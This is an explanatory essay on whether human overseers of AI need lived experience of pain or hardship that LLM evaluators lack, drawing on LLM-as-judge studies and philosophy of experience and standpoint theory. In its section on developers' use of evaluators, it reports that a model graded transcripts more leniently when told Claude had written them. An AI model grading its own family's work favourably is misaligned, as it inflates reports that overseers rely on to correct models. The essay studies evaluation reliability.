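# Whether overseers of AI need lived experience that AI evaluators lack

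## AI evaluators, human overseers and lived experience

An AI evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model that scores, ranks or flags the output of an AI system. AI companies use evaluators to train and test chatbots, work that human raters used to do. Much of the text being evaluated concerns illness, grief, disability or poverty. A language model has processed many descriptions of these things, but it has no body and has never lost a home. Some people think that an overseer, who checks and corrects an AI system's outputs, needs lived experience, meaning that they have gone through the condition in question and not only read or heard about it. Others think that reading and hearing about it can be enough.

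### How an AI evaluator ranks two replies

Suppose a woman with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes lasting pain across the body, writes to a chatbot. She has been in pain every day for six years, her test results are normal, her doctor keeps telling her to exercise, and she wants to know what else she can do. The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A says that normal results do not make the pain less real, asks how she feels the day after she exercises, and suggests one small change. Reply B is an orderly list of gradual exercise, regular sleep, talking therapy, medicines to raise with her doctor, and symptoms that call for urgent care. A human or an AI evaluator must then rank one reply above the other.

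An AI evaluator does this from a prompt that contains the woman's message, the two replies and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. The rubric might ask for a score from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. The prompt may also assign a role. In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) had the model GPT-4 score the written pain stories of 43 people with fibromyalgia. They addressed the model as "an expert psychologist specializing in evaluating pain", defined severity and disability, asked for a number from 0 to 10 for each, and told it to take account of coping and support that might lower the score. GPT-4 returned the numbers with a short explanation. An evaluator can score each of the two replies in the same way, or compare them directly and pick the better one. Reply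 B may well score higher on completeness and Reply A on empathy. The result then depends on how much each criterion counts, which a person usually decided beforehand.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take over a compact notation for the procedure from an earlier survey:

(Y, E, F) = 𝓔(T, C, X, R)

Here T is the type of evaluation (one text at a time, a pair or a longer list), C the criteria, X the text under evaluation, and R an optional reference, such as a model answer by an expert. The output consists of a result Y, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the text. The function 𝓔 can be one model, several models whose verdicts the designers combine, or a model with a person who checks it. Someone who has experienced chronic pain could write the criteria C or the reference R, or check the model's evaluation. Otherwise, that experience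 enters only through what the model learned from other people's writing.

When testing a chatbot, developers average its scores over many conversations and report the average as a measure of its quality. When training one, they use the score as a reward, which makes replies like the winning one more likely. A mistaken preference for Reply B does more damage in training, where it changes what later users in pain will read, than in testing, where it misstates the quality of one system.

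Using the same AI evaluator both to improve a system and to grade it brings a further risk, which Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call circularity. They examined search systems whose results an AI evaluator had re-ordered. The re-ordering improved the results according to human assessors. But when the same evaluator also graded the systems, twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1, while those twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 using human assessors' labels.

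### Where developers use AI evaluators

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's September report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how people and models now divide the work of evaluation. For health questions, Anthropic used HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 patient conversations. Experts wrote its more than 48,000 rubric items, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, applied them. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, internal policy experts described the users, a Claude model played them, and Anthropic graded each conversation against a rubric. Policy experts then reviewed transcripts. In a wider behaviour audit, AI investigators ran about 4,100 sessions with the new model, and Claude Mythos 5 scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions. Across the whole alignment assessment, human experts read hundreds of transcripts.

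Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between replies and to test for safety. But language models do most of the scoring in that audit, and they also serve as graders and monitors during training. Anthropic reports one relevant weakness, which is that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

AI evaluators have spread through medical research too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used them on health tasks, from diagnosis to communication with patients. The studies usually prompted the evaluators with rubrics, and some rubrics included empathy as a criterion.

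### What agreement with human raters can prove

Researchers usually check an AI evaluator by comparing its scores with those of people. Li and colleagues found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong in studies that made this check, but varied a good deal by task. They also list known distortions, in which an evaluator may favour the first answer in a pair, the longer answer, or fluent text with weak reasoning.

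Chehbouni and colleagues think that such agreement is weaker evidence than the people who rely on it suppose. An evaluator that prefers Reply B every time is reliable, but it is valid only if its scores capture the quality it is supposed to measure. Matching human ratings supports validity only if those ratings are sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues find many reasons to doubt that they are, including vague criteria and missing instructions. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of text summaries. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. Later researchers tested AI evaluators against those ratings but had the models look at summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency. These differences make a correlation between the two sets of scores hard to interpret.

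*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 11 models and 20 collections of human judgments. The researchers measured agreement on judgments by category with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored 0.84 on a test of whether replies followed instructions, but 0.01 on medical safety and −0.24 on a collection of conversations rated for safety. The low scores are partly due to how the researchers handled models that refused to judge sensitive items. They filled the gaps with random draws, which pulls agreement towards zero, though it would not by itself push it consistently below. People did not agree much on the safety conversations either, with a single human rater scoring only 0.27 against the pooled human verdict. The models date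 from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Two other observations depend less on the models' age. All the models tracked non-experts more closely than experts on graded judgments, and the researchers warn that people and models can agree because they share a bias.

Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI evaluators could spot medical replies that leave out something a patient needs for safety. They tried a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to each question. On the collection in which clinicians had marked the omissions, the best evaluator's AUC was 0.56, meaning it had a 56% chance of rating a complete reply above an incomplete one, compared with 50% for guessing. When model and clinician both called a reply incomplete,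 their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician faulted the reply for not advising the patient to avoid weights that might fall on her abdomen, while the model faulted it for leaving out pre-eclampsia and other reasons for caution. The strongest model in the study was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, so the low scores don't show how well the best evaluators of late 2026 would do.

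*EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese dialogues with patients, offers a closer parallel to the case of the two replies. It examined the items on which an AI evaluator and human raters differed most. The evaluator gave 5 out of 5 to replies that were polite, offered constructive solutions and contained no misinformation. The human raters, who were looking for emotional validation, judged them quite differently. These raters were crowd workers. Because the researchers picked the items for their large gap in ratings, the finding illustrates a kind of failure but does not measure how common it is.

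The AI evaluator did better in Amidei and colleagues' fibromyalgia study. GPT-4's scores were close to those of two pain specialists, a psychologist and a physiotherapist, with weighted agreement (which gives partial credit for near misses) above 0.95. GPT-4 tended to rate pain and disability slightly too high and spread its scores less widely. Its scores correlated less closely, at 0.43 to 0.49, with a questionnaire on which patients reported how the illness affected them. Most of the medical comparisons above measure AI evaluators against specialists rather than patients, so they show how closely an AI evaluator matches clinical expertise, which a doctor can have without ever having had chronic pain.

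### Four questions in one dispute

When people argue over whether an AI evaluator may rank the replies to the woman with fibromyalgia, they may have any of these in mind:

- What is it like to live with such pain?
- What would people who have lived with it say of the two replies?
- Which reply will in fact help her, and could either harm her?
- Who is entitled to decide which reply counts as better?

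Evidence on what the pain is like comes from people who have it, in stories such as the 43 that GPT-4 scored. Agreement scores cannot settle the philosophical question of whether a reader can learn from a story what the pain feels like, or only facts about it.

Researchers can learn how patients judge a reply by having enough of them rate it without knowing who wrote it. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, includes several studies that did something similar. In one, by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions, giving ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.70. In another, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated the empathy. Only the Armbruster study measured what patients think, and neither shows that reading the answers helped anyone.

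Judging whether a reply helps or harms someone requires evidence about what happens to them afterwards. The best evidence would come from a trial that gives different replies to comparable people and follows their pain, their daily activity and the care they seek. Expert judgment is a common substitute. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 replies from four chatbots of the time and found between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. Doctors have an advantage over patients here because, as DeLucia and colleagues point out, a patient cannot see an omission. A reply that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction reads just as well without it. But a doctor may be right that exercise helps most people with fibromyalgia and still fail to foresee that a particular woman will spend two days in bed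 after following the reply she was given.

Developers' tests often measure instead whether the reply followed a policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), complains that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm measure only this, when the most important thing is whether the reply helps or harms the user. Anthropic's policy experts went somewhat further and faulted Mythos 5.1 for sometimes acknowledging that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, even in replies that discouraged it. Someone with a history of self-harm might find that acknowledgement honest, which interviews could establish. It might still raise the risk of self-harm, and only a study of outcomes could establish that.

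For the same reason, a majority of raters can be wrong about harm. A vote shows how common an opinion is among the people who voted. If nine raters in ten prefer Reply B and its exercise plan makes the woman worse, the nine were wrong about her. The same is true of patients, since most people with a condition could favour a treatment that does nothing for it. Outcome studies cannot, however, settle who is entitled to decide. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly expects to succeed, and few people would say that the surgeon's better forecast gives him the right to decide for her.

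### Having a body and having had a hardship

Almost every adult has been in pain, ill, hungry and exhausted. Human overseers share this general experience of having a body, and language models lack it. Particular hardships are less widely shared. Chronic pain is one of the most common, affecting more than 20% of people worldwide according to a figure cited by Amidei and colleagues, and far fewer people have been homeless. Most human overseers therefore have not experienced the hardship they are judging. A rater who once broke a leg has at most what the philosopher Yuri Cath calls silver knowledge of chronic pain, which is drawn from a similar experience.

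A panel of human raters may include no one with the relevant lived experience. Bavaresco and colleagues note that datasets with several judgments per item typically have three. If three raters are chosen at random from a population in which one person in five has chronic pain, there is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them has it, and about a 10% chance that most of them do. For a hardship that one person in a hundred has experienced, about 97% of such panels would include no one who had experienced it.

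Who should oversee AI depends on which kind of experience matters. If having a body is enough, any human rater has something that an AI evaluator lacks, and keeping people in the process meets the need. If only experience of the particular hardship counts, most human raters lack it too, and the remedy is to recruit people who have been through it.

There are four views on whether overseers of AI need lived experience. The first is that only a person who has suffered in a given way knows what that suffering is like, and that no description can replace the experience. Standpoint theorists argue that disadvantaged people can achieve, through reflection and shared struggle, a critical understanding of society that others tend to miss. A third, more optimistic view is that an overseer can get what the task requires from the testimony of people who have suffered and careful estimates of how they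 would judge. The fourth is that people who must live with an AI system's effects are owed a say in how it is judged, whether or not they judge it better than anyone else.

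## The view that only experience teaches what suffering is like

The best-known argument that some knowledge comes only from experience is about colour. *What Mary Didn't Know*, by the philosopher Frank Jackson (1986), restates his thought experiment from 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how people's brains respond to a ripe tomato and what this causes them to do and say. Jackson thinks that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, which her studies had not taught her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry reports a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what seeing red is like while she was still in the room.

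Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. She does not know everything about them, since seeing red teaches her something about what they experience.
3. So some truths about other people are missing from the physical account of them.

Jackson was attacking physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. People who think overseers need lived experience don't have to take a side in that dispute. They need only the weaker claim that someone who has never had an experience cannot fully know what it is like for others. Many physicalists accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a man who has forgotten that he is John may know that John is in Amsterdam and only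 later discover that he himself is there.

Jackson is interested in what Mary learns about other people. She could not have known facts about her own experience of red, because she had not had one. But when she sees the tomato, she realises that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. On this view, an overseer who has never been in pain would likewise be missing knowledge about the experiences of everyone who has.

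Mary's textbooks are about physics and the brain, whereas a language model has also processed what people in pain write about it. Jackson considered a similar case in response to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had objected that Mary could attend lectures on the felt qualities of experience and would still learn something when she saw red. Jackson agreed, and replied that the lectures would teach her some things, such as that yellow is nearly as different from blue as white is from black, but not everything. If he is right, more descriptions of pain would improve an AI evaluator's knowledge but never complete it. Yuri Cath's work on testimony, part of the more optimistic view, challenges this.

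Having had an experience is not always enough to know when someone else is having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marianna, whom the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin invented as a companion to Mary. Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no view of the sky. She now knows what red and blue look like, but could still believe that the sky looks red to everyone else. Similarly, a rater with a bad back knows several kinds of pain, but may be wrong about which of them, if any, resembles the pain of the woman with fibromyalgia.

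### What Mary gains

On Jackson's original account, Mary gains knowledge of a fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that she gains only abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience. Lessons do not give people these abilities, but a lecture does not teach someone to ride a bicycle either, and people do not infer from this that cycling involves a special kind of fact.

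Lewis illustrated the point with an imagined machine that is easy to compare with an AI evaluator. This "smart data bank" stores what people tell it, reasons with that information and answers questions. It also has a device that makes a template of any pattern it encounters, so that it can recognise the pattern again. The machine could have a full description of a pattern but no template for it, because it had never encountered the pattern itself. In Lewis's words, "it lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information", or at most it lacks the information in a usable form.

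Jackson replied with another story about Mary, in which she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities are the same throughout, so her worry must be about whether she has learned a fact. Jackson admitted that this was not a proof. He later became a physicalist, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he no longer held that Mary learns something new about how things are.

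Sam Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, thinks that Lewis's account does not settle the question. A woman who tries wasabi can afterwards imagine it on chips and recognise it hidden in her food because she has found out how it tastes. Even learning to ride a bicycle involves finding out which feeling comes before a fall. So Mary may well gain abilities, but she gains them through knowing how the experience feels, and whether that is knowledge of a fact remains open.

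Earl Conee proposed a third account in 1994, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He thought that Mary gains acquaintance with red by experiencing it, meaning that she becomes aware of it in the most direct way possible. A person who has never been to Paris can know a great deal about it without knowing Paris itself. Similarly, Mary knew every fact about red before she was acquainted with it. Critics reply that acquaintance with a quality may be what allows a person to learn a new fact about it, in which case Mary would learn a new fact, as Jackson argued.

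Each account implies something different about an AI evaluator that has never felt pain:

| What experience gives | What the evaluator lacks | Whether it could get this without the experience |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact (Jackson in 1986) | Some truths about what the patient is going through | Not from descriptions, however many |
| Abilities (Lewis, Nemirow) | The ability to imagine, remember and recognise pain | In principle, by artificial means |
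| Acquaintance (Conee) | Direct awareness of pain, though it could know every fact | No |

Lewis allowed that a person could have the abilities without the experience, and Coleman mentions neurosurgery and magic as the means Lewis had in mind. If a surgeon could give someone the ability to imagine a taste she has never had, an engineer might one day do the same for a machine. But imagining a taste, as Coleman describes it, involves calling up something that closely resembles the original sensation. Writing convincingly about pain does not show that a model can call up something that closely resembles pain.

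The argument also depends on present models feeling nothing. What a model writes about its own feelings is poor evidence either way, because it learned to write from people who do feel. If some model did have feelings, it would face Marianna's problem, since someone would still have to show that its feelings resembled human pain.

On all three accounts, Mary can predict what other people will do. She knows all the causes and effects of seeing red, so she can work out what people will say about a sunset. The philosopher Herbert Feigl made this explicit in 1958 with a Martian that has no compassion or piety and observes a ceremony in memory of the war dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Martian can predict everything the mourners do and say, but lacks the empathy that depends on having had such feelings. Even if the knowledge argument is sound, an AI evaluator that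 knew as much as Mary or the Martian would correctly predict which of the two replies the woman with fibromyalgia would prefer and which would help her, so it would rank them correctly.

Real AI evaluators know far less than Mary, so experience matters more in practice than in the thought experiment. A person who has had chronic pain may see at once that advice to exercise more will sound like an accusation. An AI evaluator has to infer this from patterns in text, and it may fail. Thought experiments cannot show whether people with experience judge better, which is a question for the studies discussed later.

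### Grief, faith and parenthood

Most of what people ask chatbots about is more complex than colours and tastes. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), extended the argument to events that change a person's life. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child is usually both. A childless woman therefore cannot imagine what parenthood would be like for her, so she cannot base her decision on that. Paul thinks she can still choose rationally by asking instead whether she wants to find out.

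Suppose this woman asks a chatbot for advice. One draft reply summarises surveys of parents' life satisfaction. Another tells her that nobody can know in advance what parenthood will be like for them, and asks whether she wants to find out. If Paul is right, neither an AI evaluator nor a childless rater knows what the woman is trying to imagine. A parent does know, at least from their own case. But parenthood has probably also changed what the parent values, and someone who can no longer imagine life without children may not judge advice to a childless person fairly. Surveys of parents have the same weakness, although they cover more than one parent's experience.

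A widower may write that he still sets the table for two, and a believer may write that her prayers have stopped feeling as if anyone hears them. An evaluator, like Feigl's Martian, can know that the widower's habit is common after a death and that religious writers have described the believer's experience for centuries. Defenders of the experience view think that this knowledge doesn't include an understanding of why the second plate matters, and that a judge without that understanding may favour a reply that treats the plate as a symptom.

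In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath points to a tension between two plausible ideas, using falling in love and being a parent as examples. One is that a person must have had an experience to know what it is like. The other is that knowing what it is like means knowing an answer to the question "what is it like?" People can often tell each other the answers to questions, so the second idea makes the first harder to defend.

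A strict requirement of experience would also exclude almost everybody. In *I Feel Your Pain*, Atiq and Duncan ask what it would take for one person to share another's pain. Two people might have literally the same pain, wholly or in part, as twins with joined brains perhaps could. Or they might have separate pains that feel exactly alike, or alike in some respects. Atiq and Duncan conclude that ordinary people share pain only in the last sense. Two friends with sunburn both feel a burning sensation, but each feels it against a background of their own memories, fears and beliefs. This background surely matters more in grief than in sunburn. A rater who has lost his wife has felt something only partly like the grief of the widower whose message he reads, and a rater who has lost a parent has felt something less like it. The requirement therefore has to be a matter of degree, and its defenders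 need to explain how similar the experiences must be.

### From how pain feels to how bad it is

A judge could be ignorant of how pain feels without making any moral mistake, so defenders of the view need a further step to show that such a judge goes wrong. They argue that someone who burns her hand learns how a burn feels and, at the same moment, learns that it is bad and that she has reason to make it stop, without working this out from a theory. If no description could have taught her how the burn feels, and if its badness lies in how it feels, then no description could have fully taught her its badness. A judge who has never felt pain would then be missing a moral fact, or would accept the fact and give it too little weight. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2010) calls his version of this argument the normative knowledge argument.

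The assumption that pain is bad because of how it feels can be disputed. Many philosophers think that a person could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and that such a pain would not be bad in itself. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that the badness of pain can still be due to the quality of the experience, so it does not follow that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality* (2020), report one of his arguments. Kahane counts the felt dislike as part of suffering, and thinks that nobody can make sense of the idea that someone could have exactly the total experience of excruciating pain and yet be in a state that was not bad at all.

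Even if Kahane is right, the argument shows only what makes suffering bad, not how people can find out that it is bad. People knew that arsenic was dangerous long before they knew the chemistry that makes it dangerous.

Shepherd and Levy discuss several philosophers who connect feeling with moral knowledge. Preston Werner compares two people who see some youths pouring gasoline on a cat. Norma is an ordinary adult, while Pathos has a disorder of empathy and his heart does not race. Werner thinks that Norma's experience presents the act as bad and that Pathos's does not. A well-known difficulty is that wrong acts often look just like permissible ones. If one man shoots another in an alley, a witness sees the same thing whether it is murder or self-defense. Elijah Chudnoff answers that moral experience combines perception with intuition. The witness sees the situation and at the same time grasps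 a general moral truth that it illustrates, possibly one she had never considered.

Like Pathos, an AI evaluator has no racing heart, but it would almost certainly label the act as cruel. Pathos could do the same if someone had taught him about cruelty. The example makes it plausible that Norma reaches her verdict differently, but not that Pathos cannot reach it. Shepherd and Levy themselves mention the worry that feeling may contribute nothing here. What matters could be the information in a mental state, or a reliable causal link between the state and the world, and a system without feelings could have either. They take this worry very seriously but leave it unresolved.

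Atiq and Duncan defend this view more carefully. They argue that a person in pain can know many fine-grained truths about it, including how it takes over her attention and changes how everything else appears to her. Much of this knowledge fades as soon as the pain stops, just as people forget the exact taste of a fruit until they eat it again. The pain also moves her to do something about it. When she shares another person's pain and helps because of it, she acts on a fuller grasp of the reasons for helping than someone who merely knows that help is needed.

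If the detail fades that quickly, past experience of a condition is worth less than supporters of lived experience tend to assume. A rater who recovered from chronic pain ten years ago has forgotten some of what the woman with fibromyalgia knows today, so the argument favours raters who are still ill. The point about motive applies less well to an AI evaluator, whose job is to produce a score. Developers can train it to give high scores to replies that relieve suffering, whether or not it feels compassion. The woman would get the same reply either way, though an evaluator that felt nothing would deserve no credit for compassion.

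### Knowing that pain is bad without having felt it

Critics of the moral step think a judge can learn both that pain is bad and how bad it is by watching what people do about it. People in severe pain give up jobs they love, take drugs with serious side effects and sometimes say they would rather die. Atiq and Duncan cite the philosopher Richard Boyd, who thought that people normally find out through sympathy whether others are well or badly off. He considered this a contingent fact about human beings. Someone without sympathy could learn the same things less efficiently, for example from psychology books.

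Atiq and Duncan accept part of this. They think a person can know that pain is bad, and understand why a sufferer wants it to stop, without being in pain at the time. But the person they describe has felt similar pain before. Their concession applies to a healthy doctor who remembers a broken leg, but not obviously to an AI evaluator that has never felt anything.

The critics have a better case about how bad a pain is. A person can know from her own experience that her migraines are worse than her toothaches, but not whether they are worse than a stranger's fibromyalgia. An overseer who has to weigh one person's suffering against another's must therefore rely on what people report, what they can no longer do, and what they would give up to be rid of the pain. An AI evaluator can use the same evidence.

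Having felt pain does not guarantee that someone gives it the right weight, either. A torturer knows from experience that burns hurt, and uses that knowledge to choose his methods. Feeling one's own pain may reveal that it is bad for oneself, but it is a further claim that other people's pain matters too. Atiq has defended the response that the torturer would stop if he were directly aware of his victim's pain, and that his indifference is therefore a kind of ignorance. But nobody is directly aware of another person's pain, so such awareness cannot distinguish a human overseer from an AI evaluator.

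Defenders can still say that a judge who has never felt pain accepts its badness without appreciating it. Colin Marshall, whom Atiq and Duncan also discuss, compares such a judge to someone with perfect blindsight, who has correct beliefs about where everything in a room is but no visual experience of it. This person seems to lack something valuable, even though he could move around the room without bumping into anything. For oversight, much depends on whether the missing appreciation ever changes a verdict. If it leads evaluators to rank cold replies above kind ones, people should be able to detect this by comparing the evaluators' rankings with patients' rankings. A lack of appreciation that never changes a ranking may still matter to a patient who wants someone to understand her, but it is no reason to distrust the scores.

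### Doubts about introspection

The moral step relies on introspection, since the badness of pain is supposed to be obvious to anyone who feels it. Illusionists doubt that introspection is a good guide here. They hold that conscious experience, as people ordinarily conceive of it, is a kind of illusion produced by the brain. The philosopher François Kammerer argued in 2022 that anyone who accepts a materialist view of the mind must say either that felt experience does not exist or that it is very different from how it seems, which is simple, non-physical and immediately known. Either way, introspection misleads people about the nature of pain, and Kammerer concludes that they should be less confident in their introspective judgments about its value. The belief that pain is bad would then need support like any other value judgment.

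*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* defends the common-sense reply that people know they are in pain simply from experience, not by inferring it from a philosophical theory. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that pain exists, but it is less effective against Kammerer's second option, that people are in pain but are wrong about what sort of thing pain is. Kammerer's argument depends on materialism, however, so someone who still accepts Jackson's original conclusion has no reason to agree with him.

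Kammerer thinks that suffering still matters. He suggests that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and cannot make it stop. Observers can learn what animals and people want by watching how they behave, and they can also listen to what people say. An overseer who had never felt pain could then know what is bad about it in the same way as everyone else. On this view, the woman with fibromyalgia is still the best source on what she wants, and an AI evaluator that ranked the list of treatments first would be wrong if what she wanted was to be believed.

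## The view that hardship gives a critical standpoint

In six years of illness, the woman with fibromyalgia has learned something about how people and institutions work, as well as how pain feels. She has dealt with a doctor who keeps giving her the same advice, and perhaps with an employer and a benefits office that doubted her. She may know which complaints make a doctor stop listening. Standpoint theorists think this knowledge of people and institutions can develop into a critical understanding of society.

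Karl Marx similarly thought that industrial workers could see through ideas that served factory owners. In 1983 Nancy Hartsock adapted his argument to women. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* entry also names Dorothy Smith, Hilary Rose, Sandra Harding, Patricia Hill Collins, Alison Jaggar and Donna Haraway, who wanted research to start from women's lives, especially their experience of caring for others. Later writers applied the theory to race, disability and psychiatric treatment.

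### The theses of standpoint theory

Most versions of the theory combine these claims:

- Knowledge is situated, meaning that what people know depends partly on their social position.
- Some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in knowing about certain subjects. Philosophers call this the inversion thesis, because it reverses the usual ranking of who is well informed.
- A standpoint is an achievement. People reach it by reflecting critically on their position, usually together with others, and nobody has it automatically.

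Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, describes a social position as a place in a structure of power that affects people's material conditions, their dealings with others, and the concepts they have for describing their lives. It need not match a demographic category. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the example of night workers, who face similar difficulties in Seattle and Kansas City because few coffee shops in either city are open at midnight. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that philosophers have traditionally counted beliefs with such local origins as mere opinions until the beliefs break free of those origins. Standpoint theorists think that beliefs can have local origins and still be knowledge.

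The inversion thesis applies only to particular subjects. A wheelchair user may know more than an architect about where a building fails, but has no advantage in chemistry. Wylie thinks that only investigation can show which features of a person's position matter to a given question. She also reports that supporters and critics agree that a workable theory must not assume that all women, or all members of any other group, share a fixed nature, and must not imply that disadvantaged people automatically know better. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either idea, though critics often attribute both to them.

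According to the achievement thesis, the advantage is not automatic. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares gaining it to medical training. A patient and a doctor can read the same file, which records anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face. The patient may think of panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure. Toole thinks the equivalent training for social matters is consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences, notice patterns and work out what causes them. For example, a woman made uncomfortable by a colleague's remarks may take them for clumsy flirting, then recognise them as sexual harassment after hearing the same story from ten others.

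### How a disadvantage can help someone know

Toole uses the example of a restaurant bill to define the advantage. Two friends each work out their share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If both have seen the bill and are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. But if one has not seen the bill, or has drunk too much wine, the other is more likely to be right. A person has an advantage on a question if she has more relevant evidence or uses the evidence more competently. Standpoint theorists describe several ways a disadvantage could lead to either.

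The simplest argument for this view is that disadvantaged people come across different evidence. A prejudiced manager may behave well in front of colleagues and badly in front of the people he dislikes, so those people know more about him. Disadvantaged people may also have better concepts. Women developed the concept of sexual harassment in the 1970s to describe what male colleagues and bosses were doing to them, and for a time most men did not have that concept.

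Disadvantaged people also have to understand two points of view, an idea that goes back to W. E. B. Du Bois's 1903 writing on Black Americans. Someone who depends on a more powerful person needs to predict how that person will see things, whereas the powerful person can usually ignore the other side. For example, a patient with an invisible illness may worry that she will seem healthy if she is cheerful and hysterical if she cries. She has to know both how she feels and how she will look to the doctor, while the doctor can get through the appointment without imagining how he looks to her.

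Hardship can also affect which explanations come to mind. In an earlier paper, *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology*, Toole imagines two teaching assistants, Jack and Jane, who wonder why most of the students in their logic class are men. Both have heard that women are less interested in the mathematical side of philosophy, and both have heard a rumour that the lecturer has behaved inappropriately with female students. Jack supposes that women are not interested in logic, while Jane supposes that they are avoiding the lecturer. Jack has probably never had to consider harassment when choosing a class, so he does not see the rumour as relevant to enrolment, though its relevance is obvious to Jane.

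The example does not show that Jane is right. To find out, the assistants would have to ask women who chose other classes, or see whether more women enrol when someone else teaches the course. Jane's advantage is that she has thought of something worth checking. A critic may also doubt that she and Jack have the same evidence, since Jane has presumably watched other women avoid certain men. Toole replies that if any difference in background beliefs could explain a disagreement, the explanation would be trivial. That reply is not fully convincing, because what Jane has seen other women do is plainly relevant to the question. But if the critic is right, Jane still has an advantage, because she has evidence that she could share with Jack.

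Toole also describes a real experiment that the philosopher Kristen Intemann had discussed. Researchers used it to support the view that women are worse than men at visual-spatial reasoning. They had tested each woman alone in a dark room with a male researcher she did not know. It apparently did not occur to these men, working in the 1960s, that the women might have been nervous, an idea that could have changed the design of the study.

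An AI evaluator could make either kind of mistake. Suppose a patient writes that she has given up her exercise programme. An evaluator may read this as a lack of motivation and prefer a reply that encourages her to start again. Someone who has had her illness may first ask whether exercise left her in bed the next day. Once someone has thought of that question, developers can add it to the rubric, and an evaluator with no experience of illness can apply it. Lived experience is therefore most useful before the question is in the rubric.

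### Why the standpoint has to be achieved

Milanovich uses another of Toole's examples to separate a social position from a standpoint. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, attends classes on the upper floors of a Manhattan college. She has to wait for the lift and then for someone to open a door that has no automatic button. In a survey, she reports that the building is inaccessible and lists improvements. Janie, a fellow student who takes the stairs, answers that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth's answer is better, but Milanovich thinks it comes from her position alone, because Elsabeth did not need to analyse why the college had built and approved such a building.

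If she did analyse it with others, she might realise that her embarrassment about asking for help comes from other people's ideas about disability and not from her body. She might notice that she had asked only for door buttons because she expected the college to refuse anything larger. She might also find that transgender students lack a safe toilet too, which would give both groups a reason to campaign together. Milanovich counts this kind of analysis as a standpoint.

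The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright thinks that the theory would be better without the achievement thesis. He worries that educated people will decide in advance what a disadvantaged group ought to believe, and will then say that only members who agree with them have achieved the standpoint. Bright proposes to define a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among its members. He supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century. If n people (an odd number) vote independently, and each has a probability p of being right, then the probability that the majority is right is:

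P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. So a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members.

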